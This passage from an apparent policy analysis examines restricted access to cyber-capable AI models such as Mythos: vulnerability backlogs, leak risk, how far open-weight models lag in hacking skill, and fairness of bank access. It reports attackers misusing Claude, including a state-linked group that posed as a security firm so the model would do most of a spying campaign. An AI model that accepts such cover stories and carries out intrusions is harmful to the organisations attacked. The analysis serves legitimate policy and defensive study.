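| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The first delay comes from checking the findings. Six outside firms reproduce them by hand, and in November more than 31,000 candidates were still unreviewed. The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed as real, although that share includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also has not yet reported many confirmed flaws, because it lacks the capacity. Waiting makes a finding less useful, since someone else may find the flaw first. Among the findings whose details Anthropic had made public by September, 18 had been fixed before Anthropic reported them.

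The second delay is in patching. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most of the 90-day periods were still running, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the new reports added to the work of an already overloaded security community. The 90-day periods no longer explain much, because all 1,596 flaws reported by May had passed the 90-day mark well before November. Even if every known patch had gone to those flaws, more than half would still have been unpatched.

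Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's records about five months after Glasswing began. He counted 26,153 findings (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers had received under 10% of them and fixed 202, or 0.8% of the total. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245. Its dashboard listed 421 patches at the time, which Garrity could not reconcile with the 202 in its detailed ledger. Both figures are below 2% of the findings, but that percentage is somewhat unfair to maintainers, who cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Of the flaws they knew about, they had patched 6% in May and 12% in November.

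Maintainers also tend to rate flaws as less serious than the model does. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Outside firms were in between. In May, they agreed with the model's high or critical rating in 62.4% of the cases they checked. A maintainer usually knows better than a model whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, though some may play down flaws in their own work. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug and one a vulnerability. The model's ratings don't help a volunteer decide what to fix first when nine in ten findings are rated high or critical.

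### A backlog in numbers

Suppose a tool finds 200 real flaws a month in a group of open-source projects, and the maintainers can fix 20. The backlog grows by 180 a month and reaches 1,080 after six months. The table shows what happens if more people get the tool, or if the projects get more people who can fix flaws.

| Change | Found per month | Fixed per month | Total fixed after six months | Backlog after six months |
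|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 120 | 1,080 |
| Wider access doubles the findings | 400 | 20 | 120 | 2,280 |
| Repair capacity doubles | 200 | 40 | 240 | 960 |
| Repair capacity grows tenfold | 200 | 200 | 1,200 | 0 |

Doubling repair capacity doubles the number of flaws repaired, while finding twice as many flaws adds no repairs. But even doubled capacity reduces the backlog only slightly, because it starts so low. If the tool found nothing new after six months, the original maintainers would still need four and a half years to clear the backlog of 1,080 flaws.

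The flaws were in the software before anyone looked, so a long list of them doesn't make the programs weaker. It becomes dangerous if someone steals it, or if attackers with a similar model find the same flaws. Sorting the flaws more accurately by severity would help even without more staff. If only 15 of the 200 flaws were dangerous and the maintainers knew which, they could fix those each month and have time left over. But at the rates Garrity found, Claude would rate 183 of the 200 as high or critical, and the maintainers would rate about 103 that way. Even by the maintainers' judgement, one month of scanning would create five months of urgent work.

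The example separates finding flaws from fixing them, but a company like Mozilla does both. Its engineers used the model to find flaws and then fixed them, so giving such a company access does increase the number of repairs.

### Automated patching and OSS Scanner

One way to increase repair capacity is to have the model write the patches too. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning service for businesses, suggests fixes. In the three weeks after its launch, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says the customers were faster largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to go through coordinated disclosure.

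A suggested patch saves the time it takes to write one, but somebody still has to read and test it, because it might fix the reported symptom and leave the cause, or break another program that relied on the old behaviour. Claude Security requires a person to approve every patch. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, partly to automate scanning and patching. The credits pay for use of the model but not for the time people spend reviewing patches.

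OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects, addresses the delay in checking candidate vulnerabilities by sending the model's reports directly to projects that sign up, without human review. Anthropic had collected over 29,000 candidates but reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Before the launch, penetration testers examined 97 high and critical findings that an early version had produced in 48 projects. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid.

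That is a very low rate of false alarms, though Anthropic warns that reports may still exaggerate severity or misstate what a project is meant to protect against. In a statement that Pogorelec quotes, Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports the encryption software behind much of the web, called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling". Anthropic's reports were as good as human ones, and sometimes better. An attached exploit helped most, because an engineer can run it to see that the flaw is real.

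The service moves the checking from paid security firms to the maintainers. Anthropic eases this burden by setting no 90-day deadline for unchecked findings and letting projects pause the reports. It also limits the service to established projects that matter for security, and *OSS Scanner* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as built for those that already keep up with serious reports. This is sensible, because more reports would only lengthen the queue at a project that has fallen behind. But it means the service speeds up repairs mainly at projects that have time to make them, and those with the worst backlogs need a different kind of help.

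### Installing the patches

More patches also mean more work for the people who install them. Microsoft's monthly security releases contained 167 fixes in April and 966 in September, according to the security company Brinqa. An organisation that tests each update before installing it must now test far more updates or cut the testing short.

Hurried patching can itself cause failures. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws found by AI, and that the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such patching. None of the other outages has been publicly attributed to it. The government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI did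 not cause its outage.

The best measure of safety would be a fall in successful attacks, but the figures so far show neither a fall nor a surge. Attackers were already using between zero and two of the flaws that Microsoft patched in each monthly release from April to September. Garrity told Open Source Security (2026), a podcast, that the number of published vulnerabilities had risen sharply in the first half of the year while the number that attackers exploited had not grown. Defenders may be fixing flaws before criminals can exploit them, or most of the new findings may be flaws that no attacker would have bothered with. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude attacks that nobody has noticed.

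### Who can use a model directly?

The organisations that gain most from direct access can handle every step themselves, from finding a flaw to releasing the fix. Mozilla owns its code, has tests that show whether a patch breaks anything, and decides when to release an update. Cloudflare is in a similar position with the systems it runs.

A bank can use the model directly on its own programs and for other defensive work. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped staff at one Glasswing partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. No patch was involved, so vulnerability counts leave out benefits like this one.

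Small open-source projects often do better when someone else runs the model and sorts the results. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, ran Mythos scans on two Apache Software Foundation projects, and the foundation's central security team analysed the results. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* recounts that the reports were detailed enough to be useful, and that the foundation began organising scans for more of its projects with a donation from Anthropic. This way, a volunteer who maintains one Apache program doesn't have to learn to run a security model or read through its mistakes.

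Hospitals and utilities usually cannot repair the software they depend on themselves. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's scanner or a water company's pump controls, the manufacturer has to write the patch, and the hospital or water company has to find a safe time to install it. Organisations without trained staff also need a supplier to run the model on their networks. Since August, Anthropic has been working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside products that these organisations already use.

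Defenders also need protection against flaws that nobody has found or fixed yet. AISI recommends regular updates, strict control over who can log in, secure settings and thorough logs, none of which requires access to a restricted model. General defences like these can hold up well. Mozilla had redesigned Firefox to rule out one class of attack, and later found in its logs that AI models had tried that route many times and failed.

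## How much does wider access help attackers?

Every organisation that receives a restricted model gives attackers another way they could get it. A criminal might steal a login, bribe an employee or apply under the name of a real hospital. This is the main argument against a broad access mandate, which would add many recipients at once, including some that a developer would have turned away. Its weight depends on how long attackers would otherwise wait for a similar model. Measured by tests of hacking skill, that wait was roughly four to seven months in 2026.

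### More recipients, more leaks

Suppose that each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking access in a given year and that leaks are independent. The 0.5% is an invented figure, used to show how the risk grows with the number of recipients. A single recipient has a 99.5% chance of not leaking that year. If p is each recipient's chance of leaking and n is the number of recipients, the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

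If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 22% with 50 recipients, about the size of Project Glasswing in April. It is 63% with 200, the project's size in June, and nearly 100% with 2,000, which would average ten leaks a year. Careful vetting would do little to prevent at least one leak from a very long list. If it halved each recipient's risk, the chance would fall to 39% with 200 recipients, but only to 99.3% with 2,000.

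The formula counts a leak that lasts an hour the same as one that lasts a year. In practice, developers monitor their restricted models and can close an account. Customers use a closed model through an interface that the developer controls and never hold a copy. Theft of the model's parameters would be far worse, because nobody could take them back, but adding customers adds little to that risk while the parameters stay with the developer.

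A single break-in can also cause many leaks at once if recipients rely on the same contractor or login provider. If the average leak rate stays the same, this clustering makes a year without any leaks more likely but a bad year much worse. If all 200 recipients depended on one supplier and leaked only through it, the yearly chance of a leak would be 0.5% instead of 63%, but all 200 would leak together.

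The damage from a leak depends on what the organisation was given. A company that receives only scan reports can leak a list of flaws in its own software, which would harm that company and its customers. A testing firm in Anthropic's Red Team tier can leak a model that writes exploits against anyone. A mandate that gave 2,000 organisations a scanning service might therefore add less danger than one that gave 50 organisations the model with its safeguards off.

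There have been too few real leaks to measure a rate that could replace the invented 0.5%. According to Fortune (2026), a group of people used Mythos Preview without authorisation in April 2026, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, even though access was limited to about 50 organisations.

### Misuse of models on general sale

Attackers have also done damage with models that anyone could buy. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, although some of the login details it reported finding did not work.

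The spies had told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. A public model can do little to check such a story, but the people running an access programme can ask for the firm's registration and its clients' consent. Anthropic detected both operations and banned the accounts. It could not have done so if the attackers had been running a downloaded model on their own machines.

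The pattern had changed little by mid-2026. Security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) wrote in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers were using AI for reconnaissance, phishing, translation and help with code. He drew on threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft and on an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In his reading, AI had mostly strengthened methods that attackers already used.

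A company can describe misuse of its own model because it sees the traffic, but nobody sees what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private server. Reports of misuse therefore cover closed models more fully than open-weight ones, and probably understate the total.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most obvious way for attackers to end defenders' head start is to use an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay in general ability as the time between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the release of the parameters of an open-weight model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its parameters were released on 4 November. Several other major releases since 2024 were two to six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the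 average delay since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Open-weight models have tended to take longer to catch up with closed models in hacking skill. The UK's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of the gap in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was then the strongest open-weight one at these tasks. On 70 separate security problems, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. During most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written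 for Epoch AI, Barry combined results into a single index and placed the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

Long attacks may expose a weakness in open-weight models that short tests miss. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that these models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. AISI is more cautious, partly because it has fewer simulated networks to test models on than separate problems. A model that stalls halfway through an attack may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be bad at keeping a long plan going.

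A test in July showed that a model a few months behind the best can be much less capable of attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the attack once in ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but had no verified success on the harder of two sets of challenges.

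Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of that distance within months. It performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026. No earlier open-weight model had reached that level. On a small company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two; on a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). With so few attempts, the difference between the two models means little. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks.

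Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners on 9 June. On these tests, that model's head start over a freely downloadable one lasted just under five months, shorter than the six to twelve months Anthropic forecast in June. Counting from the release of Mythos Preview on 7 April, defenders had almost seven months.

Closed models have meanwhile improved. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed the institute's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. So the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed about the same, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

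Price and safeguards offer little protection once a model is open. Each successful Kimi attack cost the institute about $42. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and nobody had to modify it first. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

### Removing hacking skill before release

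Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model got better at exploiting flaws as training went on, and traced this to security material in two training stages. It removed that material from both and kept the general programming tasks. The company also stated as a principle that open releases should not extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. By Moonshot's own account, Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

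Moonshot measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. The results appear in Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
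| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material left in | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still succeeded more than twice as often as its predecessor. These figures come from Moonshot's own test, but the trimmed model also kept up with Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Much of the skill at breaking software evidently comes from general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. An attacker who found the released version too weak could also switch to DeepSeek's model or train Kimi on the missing material. Regulators therefore can't count on this method to lengthen the head start by much.

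### Does restriction mostly hurt defenders?

Saxe thinks that withholding models makes everyone less safe. Attackers and defenders can use the same model, so he thinks safety depends on who adopts it faster, and he expects defenders to do so. They outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. They also have more to gain, because a skilled, well-funded team of attackers can already break into any organisation it likes with traditional techniques. Restriction therefore denies defenders a great deal of help while barely hindering strong attackers.

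Saxe thinks attackers who want AI can take an open-weight model, strip out its safety training and train it further for hacking. He expects them to prefer that to a closed model whose developer watches and blocks them. He would make the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring and rapid response to abuse. He would also have American companies release stronger open-weight models. He fears that without them, servers throughout the democracies will run on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls. He considers that a greater danger than the extra help to attackers, and doubts that Washington and Beijing could agree to stop the spread anyway.

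The July test of Kimi K3 is good evidence against Saxe's claim about substitutes at the time he published it, on 1 July, when the best open-weight model was even weaker than K3. An attacker with only open-weight models could not produce a complete exploit for any of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models could exploit about half. Restrictions and safeguards on those closed models therefore kept a real ability out of attackers' reach that summer. By November, AISI's tests on simulated networks suggested that closed models had lost much of that advantage, which strengthened Saxe's claim.

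AISI's July analysis contains another argument against Saxe's wish for more open releases. The institute describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. It also points out that a developer can't correct a mistaken open release, because it can no longer ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. This doesn't count against Saxe's proposal for closed models, because a developer that provides wide access with monitoring keeps all of those options.

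Saxe also argues from the absence of disaster, noting that AI that helps criminals deceive people has been available for years without transforming their operations. But criminals could already write a convincing email, while few could write an exploit for a modern browser. The calm of early 2026 is also hard to interpret because developers were restricting the strongest models at the time, so both Saxe and his opponents would have expected calm.

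Saxe is confident that defenders will move faster, but too few people are available to repair the flaws AI finds. An attacker needs only one working flaw and doesn't need a maintainer's approval. Saxe wants defenders to concentrate on ordinary weaknesses such as exposed administrator pages, missing second login steps and outdated software. Most of this work, like most of what AISI similarly recommends, doesn't require the newest model. If attackers usually get in through such weaknesses, organisations lose less by waiting for a restricted model than he implies.

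Saxe expects monitoring to deter attackers from using closed models. A state-backed group used one anyway in the 2025 spying campaign, but monitoring also exposed the group. On balance, he makes a persuasive case for giving monitored access to closed models to defenders whose identity the developer can check, and a much weaker one for publishing the strongest models outright. He also urges developers and policymakers to stop restricting access, but someone could agree with that without wanting a law that forces developers to supply anyone.

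### What a shorter head start changes

The leak calculation used a full year. If open-weight models catch up sooner, a leak has less time to happen before attackers can download something similar. The same 0.5% yearly risk then gives these chances of at least one leak during the head start:

| Recipients | Four months | Seven months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 14% | 22% |
| 200 | 28% | 44% | 63% |
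| 2,000 | 96% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |

A shorter head start also makes each leak less useful to the thief. A leak at a random moment leaves, on average, half of the head start to exploit. With 200 recipients and a twelve-month head start, one expected leak gives attackers about six months of illicit use. With a four-month head start, the expected number of leaks falls to a third and each leaves about two months, so attackers can expect about 20 days of illicit use, one-ninth as much. At the same leak rate, giving 2,000 recipients access for four months would allow about as much illicit use as giving 200 access for a year. These figures assume that the developer never notices the thief, so the real ones should be lower, but the comparison holds if developers detect leaks equally well in each case.

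Delay does more harm when defenders have only a short head start. A 30-day government review would use up a quarter of a four-month head start. Software makers normally have 90 days to repair a flaw, so a defender who gets the model two months in may report one and still be waiting for the patch when attackers can find the same flaw with a free model. Early repairs also continue to protect systems after the head start ends, which is another reason to give defenders access at the beginning.

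It also becomes harder to justify restricting a model for long. In June, refusing Mythos 5 to a small security firm kept the model from anyone who might have stolen the firm's login. Since November, a thief could download Kimi instead. Withholding Mythos 5 still has some effect, because Kimi may prove weaker against defended networks and its nearly three trillion parameters require expensive hardware. But the effect is much smaller than it was, while the firm loses as much as before. The argument for restriction now applies mainly to newer models such as Mythos 5.2, which have no open-weight equal yet.

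Caution about granting access would make more sense if the gap widened to a year or more. A stolen login would then give attackers an ability they could not get elsewhere for a long time, and defenders could wait several weeks for a careful review without losing much. But nobody can tell in advance how long a gap will last. In July, Kimi K3's failure to produce a complete exploit might have suggested a long one, yet its successor matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks less than four months later. A restriction period fixed on the day of release could easily be too long or too short.

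CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) argues that restraint by one developer lasts only until others catch up. The Brussels think tank considers the lag useful for preparing, provided that access extends beyond companies as large as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. Glasswing's first partners had almost seven months with Mythos-class models before Kimi's parameters came out, while the hospitals and utilities that Anthropic invited in June had at most five.

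## Is it unfair when some firms and sectors get access first?

Giving some firms access first is not unfair in itself, because a developer that releases a dangerous model gradually has to start with somebody. It becomes unfair when there is no good reason for the order, or when those who wait are open to attack and cannot find out why they are waiting. Banks have argued about this more than any other sector, partly because central bankers have spoken up for them. Existing law gives little help to an organisation that is refused access. Competition law rarely forces a company to supply anyone, and financial supervisors can regulate a bank's existing suppliers but have no clear power to make a company supply a bank.

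### The dispute between banks

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners Anthropic named on 7 April. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY soon told investors they had access too, according to S&P Global (2026), while no eurozone bank had it by 8 May. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had meanwhile called the largest American banks together to discuss the model.

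On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, said in a speech in Rome that all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions". Koranyi reported in *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* that Nagel also called Mythos a double-edged sword and wanted authorities to prevent its misuse. His call for access did not specify which institutions are relevant or who would make Anthropic supply them.

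Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted Anthropic's UK head on 16 April as saying that British banks would get access "in the next week". Three months later, the big British lenders still had no date. Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the finance ministry's "AI champion" for the sector, said that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the UK arms of American lenders. According to Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, she saw this as a reason for Britain to build its own AI. Anthropic replied that it had begun supplying Mythos 5 outside the United States and was coordinating further access with the US government, whose export order had shut the model off for part of June.

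Importance to the financial system does not explain this order well. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20, ranked HSBC and BNP Paribas above Morgan Stanley and BNY in its 2025 list of systemically important banks, yet the two American banks got Mythos first. Anthropic may have found American banks easier to vet, or it may have wanted to start an untested programme in its own country. Those are reasonable grounds for delaying other banks' access by a few weeks, but weaker grounds for delaying it by months.

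Because of the delay, the excluded banks lost most of the head start. JPMorganChase had almost seven months before Kimi K3.1 Pro became free to download on 4 November. A British bank that had to wait until Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its scanning service on 21 August had about two and a half months. One that waited for the new application process on 6 October had four weeks.

### What supervisors have asked of banks

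Supervisors have told banks to prepare whether or not they have access. Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, emailed technology and risk chiefs at banks and insurers on 29 April, naming Mythos as a model that greatly shortens the time available to fix a flaw. Reuters obtained the email through an access-to-information request, but officials had blacked out some of OSFI's recommendations (Stanciuc, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, 2026). On 15 May the British authorities told firms to make sure they could prevent, detect and contain faster attacks (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026).

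The European Central Bank (ECB) made the most detailed demands. In July, the chair of its supervisory board wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises directly, asking each for an action plan by 31 October. The plans had to cover faster large-scale patching, closer monitoring and checks on technology suppliers, and longer-term work such as replacing outdated systems. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its yearly questionnaire on technology risk by five months. Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, says banks could add AI scanning tools "where appropriate", after assessing the tools' risks.

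By October, American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-built technology, what limits they put on AI agents and how they would shut those agents down. British supervisors wanted the largest banks to review backup systems fully separate from their main ones. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) takes these details from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

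As far as is publicly known, none of these requests obliges a bank to use Mythos, which weakens the claim that a bank cannot defend itself without it. But the ECB set the same deadline for a bank with seven months of findings as for one with none. A bank may also face a tougher standard in court. In *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), Thomas Vartanian, who heads a research centre on financial technology and cybersecurity, suggests that banks will have to work out whether the legal standard of care requires Mythos or a similar product. If judges decided that it did, a bank could be liable for lacking a tool that the developer had refused to sell it.

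### Competitive advantage, exposure and a fair hearing

Nagel's phrase about competitive distortions covers only one possible grievance. An organisation left off the list may object that its rivals have gained an advantage, that it is more exposed to attack, or that nobody gave its application a fair hearing. People often raise all three at once, but a remedy for one may not resolve the others.

*Competitive advantage* matters between firms that sell to the same customers. A bank with Mythos might suffer fewer outages, spend less on testing and win corporate clients who ask hard questions about security. The remedy is equal access for every competitor, but not necessarily for anyone outside the market. A regulator could even restore fair competition by making JPMorganChase wait for the others, though this would leave more flaws unrepaired.

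The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, raises a broader version of this worry in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). It argues that giving access to only some categories of institution, or only some countries, would fragment the EU's single market in finance. Neither Nagel nor the ESRB has pointed to customers who moved their business because a bank had Mythos, and a lead of a few months in finding flaws seems unlikely to change market shares much. The concern would be more serious if the same few banks kept getting access first.

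*Exposure to attack* is a stronger ground for intervention, because the harm spreads beyond the organisation that lacks the tool. Banks are linked through payments and shared suppliers, and the ESRB warns that the weakest may threaten the rest. Giving all banks access on equal terms would not solve this, because, as the ESRB notes in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), some defensive costs, including software licences, staff and dealings with regulators, do not shrink with the size of the bank.

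Suppose using a restricted model properly costs any bank $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a bank with $10 billion in revenue, and 5% for one with $40 million. If Anthropic offered both banks the same contract on the same day, the small bank could no longer complain of discrimination, but it would probably not sign. Reducing the small bank's exposure would require treating it better than the large one, for instance by giving it a subsidised scanning service. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes so that institutions can respond together, which would spread the fixed cost over many members.

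*A fair hearing* means that applicants know the criteria, get a decision within a reasonable time, learn the reasons for a refusal and can ask someone else to review it. In July, the British banks had good grounds to complain that they had not received one, whatever the merits of their applications. Anthropic has since addressed part of this complaint by publishing its tiers and target times. But applicants still lack an independent review, and a developer cannot fully explain a refusal that a government requested.

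If Anthropic refused a small bank access to its model because the bank's login security was poor, a letter explaining why and a chance to appeal would give the bank a fair hearing but leave it as exposed as before. A free scan of its systems would make it safer, even if nobody explained the refusal. Neither would make the bank equal to a competitor that can use the model directly.

### Organisations with less bargaining power

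Small banks have to rely on trade associations to argue for them, while large banks have central bank governors. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) had approached Glasswing members, the Treasury and the White House by mid-April, and had set up a group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states to advise on AI, according to ICBA (2026). After the June executive order named community banks among the organisations to be helped, ICBA wrote in *Fed’s Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026) that it hoped for "equitable access to federal AI security resources", which is a request for help more than for the model.

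Of the 961 banks that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises in the United States, 695 have less than $1 billion in assets and only 54 have more than $10 billion, according to OCC (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that "banks of all sizes" had raised concerns about access to Mythos. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), she acknowledged that small banks may lack the resources of their larger peers, but she praised a meeting held for the largest banks.

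Other sectors have far more organisations than banking. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems and more than 90,000 local governments, counting school and other special districts. Project Glasswing had about 200 members worldwide in June, too few to include even one in every hundred of those water systems, so these organisations could never realistically have expected a place.

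Water utilities, small hospitals and town halls have a different grievance from a bank's. A town's water utility has no competitors, so it loses no business when another utility gets Mythos first. It does lose if attackers move on from well-defended targets to easier ones. A small hospital is in much the same position, since it most fears an attack that locks its records and forces it to turn ambulances away. Town halls often have one or two people looking after all their computers. For all of these organisations, access on equal terms would be almost useless without someone to run the tool, check its findings and make the repairs.

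Volunteer maintainers of open-source software also have reason to complain, because other people's access creates work for them. A company that scans an open-source program with Mythos benefits from learning about its flaws, but the volunteers have to make the urgent repairs. Maintainers already have far more reports from Anthropic than they can handle, so giving them the model would not make up for the extra work. It would be fairer to expect organisations with early access to send a tested patch, or money for someone's time, with each report.

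### Does serving software suppliers first protect everyone else?

Developers have a good reply to much of this. Most organisations run software that others wrote, so one repair by Microsoft or Cisco can protect millions of customers who don't have access to Mythos. If a flaw lies in a program that 1,000 banks use, giving the model to the program's maker could lead to one repair that reaches all of them, while giving it to the banks could lead to 1,000 reports of the same flaw, which the maker would still have to fix.

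Some excluded banks relied on their suppliers' access. ING, the largest Dutch bank, told S&P Global that it was working with selected suppliers that had access to Mythos. The Swiss bank UBS was in close contact with technology partners that were testing it. Kutler and Weldon note that Broadridge, which supplies technology to much of the financial industry, joined Glasswing in June, although its chief executive talked about using the models on Broadridge's own systems.

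The argument fails for software that no outside supplier maintains. Many large banks run programs that their own staff wrote decades ago, and no launch partner will scan those. It also fails for outdated products. If a hospital's scanner runs on an operating system that its maker stopped updating years ago, Mythos may well find a flaw, but nobody will issue a patch. The ESRB adds that old systems are hard to improve because they were often not designed with security in mind.

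A supplier can also repair its firewall without knowing that a utility's custom settings have left the administrator's page open to the internet. Customers may be slow to install the repair, or the supplier slow to write it. In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported a call for authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

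Giving suppliers early access can increase the risk to customers that cannot keep up with the extra patches, because attackers can also learn from the patches. A water company, for example, may have to leave its pumps unpatched until the next planned shutdown, while a large bank can hire more testers.

Giving suppliers access first is therefore a sound rule for common, current software, provided that they release fixes. Organisations with custom or outdated systems need separate help. That could be direct access for a bank with its own programmers, but a hospital is more likely to need money to replace an old machine or an engineer to isolate it from the rest of the network.

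### Could competition law force a developer to supply?

An organisation that is denied access might go to court to get it. In the EU, it would rely on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. Refusing to supply can be an abuse, but the Court of Justice set strict conditions for this in *Oscar Bronner* (1998).

Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with under 4% of daily circulation. He wanted a much larger rival, Mediaprint, to deliver it through the country's only nationwide home-delivery network for newspapers. The Court held that Mediaprint would have to agree only if its refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in the newspaper market and had no objective justification, and if the service was indispensable to Bronner's business. Home delivery was not indispensable,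 because readers could also get newspapers by post or from shops and kiosks. Bronner would also have had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's, not just that his own newspaper was too small to pay for one.

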